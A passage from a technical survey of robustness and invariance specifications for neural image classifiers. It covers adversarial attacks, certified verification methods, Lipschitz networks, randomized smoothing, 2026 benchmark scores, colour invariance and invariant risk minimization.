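Giving up premise 3 means limiting how far each logit may move instead of requiring the label to stay the same. If each of ten steps can move a logit by up to c, the logit can move by 10c in total, so the label can change along the way. The chain argument then gives a minimum for c. Suppose the logit for the digit 3 leads by 1.5 at one end and trails by 1.5 at the other. The lead changes by 3 over ten steps, and each step can change it by at most 2c because both logits can move, so c must be at least 0.15. For this reason, Casadio and colleagues consider standard and Lipschitz robustness desirable everywhere, and classification robustness desirable only away from boundaries.

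The usual solution is to drop premise 2 and require robustness only near data, so the label can change in the gaps between the balls around known images. A classifier can satisfy this specification if images with different labels are more than 2r apart. If the ball around a 3 overlaps the ball around an 8, a picture in the overlap would need both labels, and no classifier can satisfy the specification. The drawback is that the specification does not constrain the classifier outside the balls.

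We can give up premise 1 when some features are categorical. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that compare two people only if all their categorical features match. No chain of small steps then leads from one category to another, so the label may differ between categories. But the argument still applies within each category, so the continuous features can't affect the label there.

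A more flexible repair gives the classifier an extra output, written ⊥, that means "not robust here". *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds such a classifier from upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the logits. If the top logit's lead is too small to guarantee that the label stays the same within radius r, the classifier outputs ⊥. Otherwise it outputs the original network's label, and that network is provably robust at the input. The global specification then requires that any two inputs within r of each other get the same label unless at least one gets ⊥.

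Guaranteeing each real label within r/2 is enough to satisfy this at radius r. If two inputs at most r apart both have real labels, the point halfway between them lies within r/2 of both, so it must have both labels, which are therefore equal. For example, with r = 0.2 in Euclidean distance, the linear classifier with weights 3 and 4 answers ⊥ whenever the score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Crossing this band changes the score by more than 1, which takes a step longer than 0.2. Every chain of steps no longer than 0.2 from "yes" to "no" therefore lands in the band at least once.

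A classifier that always answers ⊥ satisfies the specification perfectly, so the guarantee is meaningless unless we also know what share of real inputs get a label other than ⊥. Loose Lipschitz bounds lower that share. With a bound like the one for AlexNet, the classifier would answer ⊥ almost everywhere at any useful radius. Boetius and Leue see an advantage in having ⊥ available for inputs of pure noise, where nobody needs a robust answer.

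Athavale and colleagues use the network's own confidence instead, meaning its largest softmax probability. Their condition is

d(x, x′) ≤ r and confidence(x) > κ ⟹ label(x) = label(x′), for all x and x′.

Labels may now change near a boundary, as long as the network is unsure there. The researchers tested this on four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data. On a credit-risk network, they found violations for κ below 0.7 and proved that the property holds for κ above 0.75, even at the larger distances they tried.

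For the other three networks, the proofs held for confidence above 0.5, which may be a worse result than a proof that holds only above a higher threshold. Two of these networks predict whether someone earns over $50,000 and whether a law student will pass the bar exam. With only two labels, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. The chain argument then applies almost unchanged, and a network that satisfies the condition must give the same answer to any two people connected by a chain of small steps. The bar exam network could give every student the same answer and still reach its 94% accuracy if nearly all the students in the data passed.

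The condition also depends on the network's own confidence scores. Dividing all the logits by ten doesn't change any labels, but it brings the probabilities closer together. For the cat photograph, it lowers the confidence from 78% to 38%. The rescaled network could satisfy the condition at κ = 0.75 simply because it is never that confident, even though it is no more stable than before. As with ⊥, a proof means little unless we also know what share of real inputs it covers.

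### What the small ball stands for

People justify the small-ball condition in at least three ways: as protection against an attacker, as tolerance of sensor noise, and as a minimum that any sensible classifier would meet.

Sensor noise is a weak justification for a worst-case requirement. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random points from the balls, the points always satisfied standard robustness, and they satisfied a strict form of classification robustness more than 98% of the time. Yet on slightly smaller networks of the same design, the verifier could prove classification robustness for only a few per cent of the images, except where Lipschitz training had helped. Random camera noise would hardly ever produce the violations that rule out a proof, so an engineer who cares only about noise could instead measure how often it causes errors.

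The dispute is mostly about whether real attackers are limited to small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and in 2018 they could not find a compelling one. A popular example was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over instead, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original image to stay close to.

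An attacker may not need to perturb an image to get an error. If a classifier mislabels one ordinary image in a hundred, someone who keeps submitting ordinary images can expect an error after about a hundred tries. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images.

They also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which had been trained for an L∞ radius of 0.3 and had withstood every attack within that radius. When the attacker could change the background pixels by any amount but not the digit, the defence failed on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. A larger radius would not stop the background attack, because a ball big enough to include the altered images would also include images of other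 digits.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, states in the text that he disagrees with part of it. He considers ordinary test error the wrong measure of security, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Adversarial examples often have these properties. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. When they took adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the other network mislabelled 43% of them. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a network without access to it.

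Goodfellow's proposal is to weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often an attacker is present. If that share is p, a classifier's expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + p × accuracy under attack.

In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was more robust than the undefended one but was not the best choice for any p. The calculation still assumes that the attacker stays inside the ball, so it addresses the objection about test error but not the one about stop signs.

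Robustness within a small ball is easier to defend as a minimum requirement, whether or not there is an attacker. Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as a nearby input on which the network changes its label and a person would not, and they keep the word "adversarial" only for historical reasons. On this view, such an input shows that the network's label depends on something that people rightly ignore. Such inputs also matter for security, since an attacker who may alter a picture freely may also alter it slightly. But a certificate for the small ball gives no protection against an attacker whose changes fall outside the ball, as the background attack shows.

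Studying small balls also makes testing easier. Testing a classifier on a new picture requires knowing the right label, and people can't label every possible picture. A picture very close to a labelled one almost certainly has the same right label, so one label covers a whole ball of test cases. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the problem in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the solutions had not carried over. The best ones trained directly on perturbations within the chosen ball and seemed not to generalise to other kinds of attack.

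## How robustness is tested and proved

A network small enough to check by hand makes the methods easier to compare. It has two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

The network outputs "yes" when the score is positive. At the point (1, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so the score is 1. The specification requires the output to stay "yes" as long as neither input changes by more than r.

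If r is below 0.5, x₁ stays larger than |x₂| everywhere in this ball. Both ReLUs have positive inputs and output them unchanged, so x₂ cancels and the score is 2x₁ − 1. Its lowest value is 1 − 2r, so the specification holds for every r below 0.5 and fails from 0.5 upwards. At r = 0.4, the true range of the score is [0.2, 1.8]. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for an image classifier with thousands of ReLUs.

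### Projected gradient attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient ascent. (Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD.) It searches the ball for an input that makes F positive, where F is the violation, here minus the score. For an L∞ ball, it works as follows:

1. Start at the given input, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of F, which is the rate at which F changes with each input coordinate. Training computes the same kind of gradient for the weights. Here the weights stay fixed.
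3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in whichever direction raises F.
4. Project back into the ball: if a coordinate has moved further than r from its original value, reset it to the nearest allowed value. For images, also keep each pixel between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until F is positive or the steps run out, then try again from another starting point.

On the small network, with r = 0.6 and steps of 0.2, the gradient at (1, 0) has only an x₁ component. The attack lowers x₁ to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the score falls to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, so the third step finds a counterexample. With r = 0.4, the attack stays at x₁ = 0.6, where the score is 0.2, because the projection undoes every further step. The attack finds no counterexample, and in this case none exists.

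A serious attack on an image classifier runs for much longer. For one benchmark in the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, contributors removed easily broken images beforehand by running an attack for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

The attack depends on the gradient, so it can fail on a fragile network whose gradients are uninformative. For example, if the developer multiplies all the network's logits by 100, no label changes, so the network is exactly as fragile as before. But for the cat photograph, whose logits were 4.1, 2.6 and 1.3, "cat" now leads "dog" by 150. The probability of "dog" is about e^(−150), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that uses the usual training loss, which depends on the probabilities, then gets a gradient of exactly zero and makes no progress. An attack that uses the logits directly avoids this problem.

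Attacks can also be weak because they take too few steps or start from only one point. Kohli and colleagues reported in 2019 that models that looked robust under such attacks could drop to essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it stops the known attacks, and then someone weakens it with a stronger attack or just a better-tuned one.

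Part of the solution was to stop defenders from choosing the attacks used to test their models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The result is still only an adversarial bound, but it's much harder to inflate by accident.

### Adversarial training

Developers can also use the attack to train the network. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss,

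(1/m) Σ_i max { loss(w, x, y_i) : d(x, x_i) ≤ r },

where x_i is a training image and y_i its label. At each step, the procedure attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the images that the attack found.

The attack used to estimate the maximum in this formula finds a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one, so the procedure minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. A low value may mean that the network is robust, or only that this attack no longer works on it. Adversarial training therefore produces no certificate. It does produce the highest reported scores under attack, but it needs a lot of data and computation. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model that reaches 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The developers' scaling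 law levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each input and activation in a network with a range certain to contain it. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The highest possible value uses the opposite ends of those ranges. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of its input range gives the two ends of its output range.

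On the small network, the ranges are:

| Quantity | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| x₂ | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| h₁ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.2, 1.8] |
| h₂ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.2, 1.8] |
| Score, computed | [0.6, 1.4] | [−0.6, 2.6] |
| Score, true | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.2, 1.8] |

At r = 0.1, the computed range is wider than the true one but entirely positive, which proves the specification. At r = 0.4, the computed range includes negative scores, so it doesn't prove the specification, even though the specification holds. The computed lower limit of −0.6 comes from adding two values that can't occur together. When x₁ is 0.6, h₁ is 0.2 only if x₂ = 0.4, and h₂ is 0.2 only if x₂ = −0.4. The method keeps a separate range for each quantity and ignores that h₁ and h₂ both depend on the same x₂. In general, the computed lower limit is 1 − 4r, so interval bounds prove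 the specification only for r below 0.25, half the true limit.

In a deep network, this slack tends to grow from layer to layer. But interval bounds take only about as much computation as running the network twice, and developers can differentiate them with respect to the weights. This allows certified training, in which the loss includes the computed worst case instead of the worst case an attack found. The training then changes the network until even these crude bounds are tight enough. Kohli and colleagues report that in 2018 the method lowered the best provable error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although most people had expected little from it.

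The bounds are tighter if the verifier keeps formulas instead of numbers. At r = 0.4, both ReLUs in the small network always receive positive inputs, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. The output is then 2x₁ − 1, and the computed range equals the true one.

This stops being exact when a ReLU's input z may be on either side of zero. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier can still put the ReLU between two straight lines,

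αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to this kind of bound. The verifier adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest final bound it can. Some space remains between the lines, and it can include outputs that the network never produces.

### Exact verifiers

An exact, or complete, verifier removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network, at r = 0.4, it could cut the range of x₂ into eight strips of width 0.1. Interval bounds give a lowest score of 0.1 within each strip, so the eight proofs together establish what a single proof over the whole range could not. An image has too many pixels for this, so verifiers usually split on whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, since the ReLU is a straight line in either case. Good bounds settle most cases early, but in the worst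 case the number of cases doubles with every undecided ReLU, and 100 of them would give about 10³⁰ cases. Some verifiers instead pass small networks to a general-purpose optimisation solver. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, taken from traditional program checking, in which the verifier tests any counterexample from a simplified model on the real system. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier refines the model and tries again.

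The networks in the main set of the 2026 competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest, the photograph classifier VGG-16, had only 18 cases, and in some of them only a single pixel could change, so its inclusion doesn't mean that verifiers can prove much about it.

Two of the other benchmarks are a better guide to what exact verifiers can handle. They use residual networks, a common image-classifier design, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Together they contain 400 cases, chosen after the contributors removed those that a basic bounding method could prove. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the whole main set, so even if all 209 failures were on these two benchmarks, it settled at least 191 of the 400, with 100 seconds allowed for each. These networks are about a thousand times the size that Qin and colleagues gave as the limit for complete methods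 in 2019. The comparison somewhat overstates the verifiers' progress, because the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with the same basic bounds, which makes networks easier to verify.

The competition also shows how reliable the tools are. Agate had 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include faulty or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. They may miss some false proofs, because the judges can detect one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox reports that a property holds when a search over sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. The competition's tally of proofs therefore includes some answers that don't establish the property.

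For 2026, Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples, which must now lie exactly within the input set. Earlier rules tolerated small rounding errors, so a tool could "refute" a true property with a point slightly outside the ball, and in principle both this answer and a correct proof could count as right. Eventually, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

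This would also help with tools like Vibecheck, which came second. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 cases, only 56 fewer than the winner, and does not appear on the organisers' list of incorrect results. That is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence of correctness than a proof that someone can check independently.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

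Szegedy and colleagues' product of layer bounds for AlexNet came to about 790,000, far too large to certify anything. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by fixing the constant first and then building a network that can't exceed it. If the list of logits never moves by more than L times the Euclidean distance that the input moves, the label can't change within

C(x) = (top logit − second logit) / (√2 · L).

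The √2 appears because two logits can change at once. If the top logit falls by t and the second rises by t, the lead shrinks by 2t, but the logit vector moves a Euclidean distance of only √2 · t. For the cat photograph, with a lead of 1.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.06. Computing it requires one ordinary run of the network and no separate verifier.

On the small network, the certificate is exact for Euclidean distance. The first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, which respond to perpendicular directions, so it stretches every change in the input by exactly √2. The ReLUs never increase distances, and the final sum stretches them by at most √2, so L = 2. Since there is a single score and no second logit, the certified radius is the score divided by L, or 1/2, which is the distance from (1, 0) to the nearest point that isn't a "yes", at (0.5, 0). The certificate is less precise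 for other distances. An L∞ ball of radius r has corners at a Euclidean distance of √2 · r from its center, so it lies inside the certified region only for r up to about 0.35, although the true limit is 0.5.

Matrices that preserve all lengths, called orthogonal matrices, have L = 1 and keep the bound given by the product of the layers' L values tight. Brau and colleagues group the methods for obtaining them by where the developer imposes the constraint. Adding a penalty to the loss is simple, but leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The developer can also compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose result always satisfies the constraint, but this formula becomes part of the network and adds computation to training. A third option is to change the training algorithm so that each update goes from one orthogonal matrix to another.

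Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use the third option. Their updates require a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. They approximate it with the first few terms of a series, which is accurate enough because large networks are trained in small steps. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. They also had to replace convolutions, the operations that most image classifiers use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly changing its sign. So their network shifts some of its features by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

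A useful certificate needs both a known Lipschitz constant and a large lead. Developers train with a loss that penalises any lead below √2 · L · r. Without a known constant, even a large lead can shrink to zero within a short distance. Brau and colleagues plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary network, where it drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

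The survey also notes that attention, the core operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the researchers know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Another limitation it lists is that a certificate proves only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only certified images that are also labeled correctly.

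A team that formally verified a certifier found exploitable flaws in the reference code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, the classifier with the extra output ⊥. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although the images had adversarial examples within that distance. More generally, Brau and colleagues note that a common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius.

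### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f without access to f's weights. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. The idea developed from differential privacy.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g provably keeps its label within the Euclidean radius

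R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reason is that moving x a short way moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much, however erratic f is. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate in disguise: on the Φ⁻¹ scale, each label's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

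Suppose σ = 0.5, and f labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". A standard statistical calculation shows that p_A is at least 0.90, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. The other labels then share at most 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

This guarantee applies only to g. The original classifier f may still have an adversarial example right next to x, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee. The guarantee also has a 0.1% chance of error, which allows for about ten certificates based on an unlucky sample in every 10,000 images.

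The method is also slow, since each label in the example took 1,000 runs of the network. Even if f had labelled all 1,000 copies "cat", the same calculation would give p_A ≥ 0.993 and a radius of only 1.23. Certifying a larger radius takes either many more samples or a larger σ, and a larger σ makes the picture harder for f to recognise.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives recent results for image classifiers. "Ordinary" is the accuracy on unaltered test images.

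| Dataset | Distance and radius | Type of result | Ordinary | Robust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Attacked, best listed model | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Certified | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
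| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | Attacked, mean of 30 models | 73.12% | 46.69% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Certified | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Certified | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet average includes models from as early as 2019, so the best current models do better. The two certified ImageNet results come from separately trained networks. The table includes only deterministic certificates, so it leaves out randomized smoothing.

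The Euclidean results look much better than the L∞ ones mainly because the balls are smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. A Euclidean distance of 36/255 is enough to change every one of them by about 0.65/255, or a single one by 36/255. The corners of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 are more than twelve times that distance from the image. We can therefore infer very little about robustness in the L∞ ball from a certified accuracy of 81.7% in the Euclidean one.

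The first two rows use the same ball, but the certified score is less than half the attacked one. Verifier timeouts explain little of this gap. α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of the images for the certified network, so the true share of images on which that network is robust is at most 36.83%. The network is less robust than the attacked model appears to be, because the training that makes a network easy to verify also restricts what it can learn. A wider version did no better, with a certified share of 34.60%. For the attacked model, 75.28% is only an upper limit. Its true share is probably well above 36.83%, given how much effort has gone into AutoAttack, but nobody has proved that.

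More data helps both kinds of training. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set of a network with 256 million parameters, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Without the extra images, enlarging the network further had lowered its certified accuracy. However, each further gain takes more data than the last. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, so a gain of twenty points would take sixteen times the data.

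## Invariance to irrelevant changes, and the colour of digits

All the scores in the last section concern small changes to the pixels. Repainting a red 7 green changes the pixels a great deal, but the digit is still a 7. Invariance requires a classifier's output to stay the same under every transformation in a stated set, however much the input changes.

### Equivalent inputs, transformations and generators

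Two pictures are equivalent here if one is a recoloured copy of the other. This sorts all pictures into equivalence classes, and a classifier is invariant to colour if it gives the same output for every picture in a class. If A is a recoloured B and B is a recoloured C, then A is a recoloured C. Closeness doesn't carry over in this way. A chain of small changes can connect any two pictures, so a classifier that keeps its label within a ball around every input has to give every picture the same label. A chain of recolourings never turns a 3 into an 8, so a classifier can be invariant to colour for every picture and still be useful.

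One can also list the transformations. If T is a set of transformations and S the input set, the requirement is

f(t(x)) = f(x), for every x in S and every t in T.

This form can require more than its author intended. Suppose T contains the rotations of up to 10° and S contains every image. Eighteen rotations of 10° make a half-turn, so a classifier that satisfies the requirement must give an image the same label after a half-turn, and it can't tell a 6 from a 9.

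Some irrelevant changes, such as different lighting on a face, are hard to write as a formula. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, use a generator instead, which is a network that produces images from lists of numbers. Suppose a generator G builds each picture from two groups of numbers, a and b, where only a has any bearing on the label:

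P(y | a, b) = P(y | a).

For coloured digits, a would describe the shape and b the colour. The classifier should then satisfy

f(G(a, b)) = f(G(a, b′)), for all a, b and b′.

They train for this with the adversarial method from the last section, but search for the worst case over b instead of over a ball of pixel changes.

### What invariance is not

A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Pure red is (1, 0, 0) and pure green is (0, 1, 0), so repainting a pure red stroke pure green changes two of the three numbers in each of its pixels by their full range. An L∞ ball around the red digit must have radius at least 1 to contain the green one, and a ball that large contains every possible picture. Recolouring a stroke of 100 pixels moves the picture a Euclidean distance of √200, or about 14, while the largest Euclidean radius in the table of scores was 1. A small-ball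 certificate therefore doesn't cover recolouring, and colour invariance doesn't protect against small changes to the shape of the stroke.

Removing the correlation between colour and label from a dataset doesn't guarantee invariance either, and nor does checking that a classifier's answers are uncorrelated with colour. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of 3s and 8s, half of each red and half green, and a classifier answers "3" for red 3s and green 8s and "8" for the rest. It answers "3" for half the pictures of each colour, so its answers are statistically independent of colour, yet switching the colour of any picture changes the classifier's answer. Among fairness criteria, demographic parity likewise requires only statistical independence, while the flip test requires invariance.

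Equivariance is a weaker requirement than invariance. It says that when the input changes, the output changes in a known, matching way:

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)),

where t′ is the change to the output that corresponds to t. If t′ does nothing, this is invariance. A program that outlines the tumour in a scan should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the picture. A program that only answers whether there is a tumour should be invariant to them.

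### Removing colour exactly

The obvious way to make a digit classifier ignore colour is to convert its input to greyscale. The usual conversion weights the three channels by how bright they look to people:

grey = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue.

After conversion to greyscale, a pure green stroke has a grey level of 0.587, a red one 0.299 and a blue one 0.114, so the grey level still depends on the original colour. If a classifier's score is ten times the average grey level of certain pixels, minus 4, a green stroke through those pixels scores 1.87 and a red one −1.01, so the label changes.

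This leak probably shows up in an experiment in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello et al., 2023), which gave each of the ten digits its own typical hue and varied how closely the pictures matched it. A network given only greyscale versions scored 89.89% when every digit had exactly one hue and 79.94% when the hues were almost random. If the grey pictures had carried no trace of colour, the two scores should have been about equal.

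For a digit of one colour on a black background, the leak has an exact repair. Let s_i be the strength of the stroke at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and let the colour be (k_R, k_G, k_B). The grey level at pixel i is

g_i = s_i · K, where K = 0.299 k_R + 0.587 k_G + 0.114 k_B.

The colour affects the whole picture only through the single factor K, and dividing by the brightest grey level removes it:

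g_i / max_j g_j = s_i K / (K · max_j s_j) = s_i / max_j s_j.

The result is the same for every colour except black, for which K is zero. Any classifier that receives only these divided pictures is exactly invariant to the digit's colour, whatever its weights or the colours in its training data. The line of algebra above proves this, apart from rounding in the stored pictures, so there is no need to run a verifier.

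The proof depends on the black background. A pure red stroke on a green background of strength 0.51 has the same grey level as its surroundings, so the digit disappears. The division also makes the classifier sensitive to small changes when the digit is dark. A blue digit with colour (0, 0, 0.1) has a peak grey level of only 0.0114. Raising all three channels of one background pixel by 0.01 raises its grey level by 0.01, which becomes 0.88 after the division, nearly as bright as the stroke. The classifier satisfies the invariance requirement but could fail a very mild robustness requirement on the same picture.

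### Random and worst-case recolouring

Gowal and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to ignore colour when colour predicts the label in its training data. In their Color-MNIST, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own average colour in the training set, and σ controls how much individual images vary around that average. The colours in the test set are random. When σ is small, a classifier can do well in training by recognising ten colours, but a classifier that does this fails on the test set.

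The researchers trained a generator on the same coloured digits and used it to repaint the training pictures in two ways. One method picked the new colour at random from those the generator produces, and the other searched for a colour that made the current classifier fail. At every σ they tried, both methods beat ordinary training, small-ball adversarial training, and a method that blends pairs of training pictures.

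The two methods differ when the generator rarely produces some colours. For the clearest comparison, the researchers limited the digits to pure red, green and blue, used a linear classifier, and trained the generator on mostly red digits. The test accuracies of Gowal and colleagues were:

| Generator's training digits | Random recolouring | Worst-case recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
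| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

A linear classifier has separate weights for each channel, and a pure green digit uses only the green ones. Training on red digits therefore teaches it almost nothing about green digits. With the most biased generator, only about one random repainting in a thousand produces another colour. If the classifier still got 88% of the red test digits right, it must have got only about 36% of the green and blue ones right. A search for failures quickly finds green and blue, because the classifier gets those colours wrong.

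With the unbiased generator, random recolouring did 3.5 points better than the worst-case search, which the researchers suggest is because adversarial training can be unstable. The advantage of the worst-case search also shrank with a stronger classifier and ordinary mixed colours. Even when they trained the generator mostly on zeros, and so mostly on the colour of zeros, a convolutional network reached 97.63% with random recolouring and 98.79% with the worst case. The 31-point gap in the table comes from a setting built to favour the search, and is therefore close to the most it could gain.

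These figures measure accuracy on repainted digits and do not prove invariance. The search starts from five random colours and stays close to each, so it can miss a colour in which the classifier mislabels the digit.

The same team repeated the comparison on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. The irrelevant factor b was the generator's fine-detail numbers, which mainly affect the colour scheme, including things like skin tone and make-up. For recognising a smile, worst-case mixing cut the error rate from 9.78% to 7.71%, and it also gave the highest accuracy on the three other attributes tested. Treating make-up as irrelevant is sensible for a smile detector but would be a mistake for a classifier meant to detect make-up, so the generator alone can't determine what should count as irrelevant.

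### Learning from several environments what to ignore

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to identify irrelevant features from data, so that nobody has to name them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates the method with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can learn to recognise the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape doesn't. IRM needs training data sorted into environments, such as these countries, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

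More exactly, let Φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the classifier on top of it, and R^e the average loss in environment e. IRM minimises the sum of the R^e under the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment. This is hard to optimise directly, so the researchers use a penalty in a version called IRMv1:

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

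Here Φ outputs the logit and w is a dummy factor that multiplies it. If scaling the logits slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to w isn't zero there and the penalty is positive.

Their Colored MNIST has two labels, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each picture is coloured green to match label 0 or red to match label 1. The colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. The best logit for a red digit is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so a classifier based on colour can't be optimal in both. If the classifier uses only shape, the best logit for a digit from 5 to 9 is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments.

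Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, because the network relied mostly on colour. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained only on greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. The wrong labels limit the expected accuracy of any classifier that ignores colour to 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues call the greyscale network perfectly invariant by construction, which is true if the conversion gives red and green equal weight. IRM's lower test accuracy suggests that its network still used colour a little.

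These results can't be compared directly with those of Gowal and colleagues, whose task has ten labels and no deliberate labelling errors. The two experiments also treat colour as irrelevant for different reasons. In Gowal and colleagues' digits, the shape fully determines the label, so colour adds nothing once the shape is known. In Colored MNIST, a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with 75% probability, but in the second training environment this rises to 96% if the digit is also red. Someone who knew that future pictures would come from that environment should therefore use the colour. Colour is irrelevant in Colored MNIST only in the sense that its relation to the label isn't stable across environments.

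IRM can therefore remove only features whose relation to the label varies between the training environments. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both environments, IRM's objective would not have discouraged the classifier from using it.

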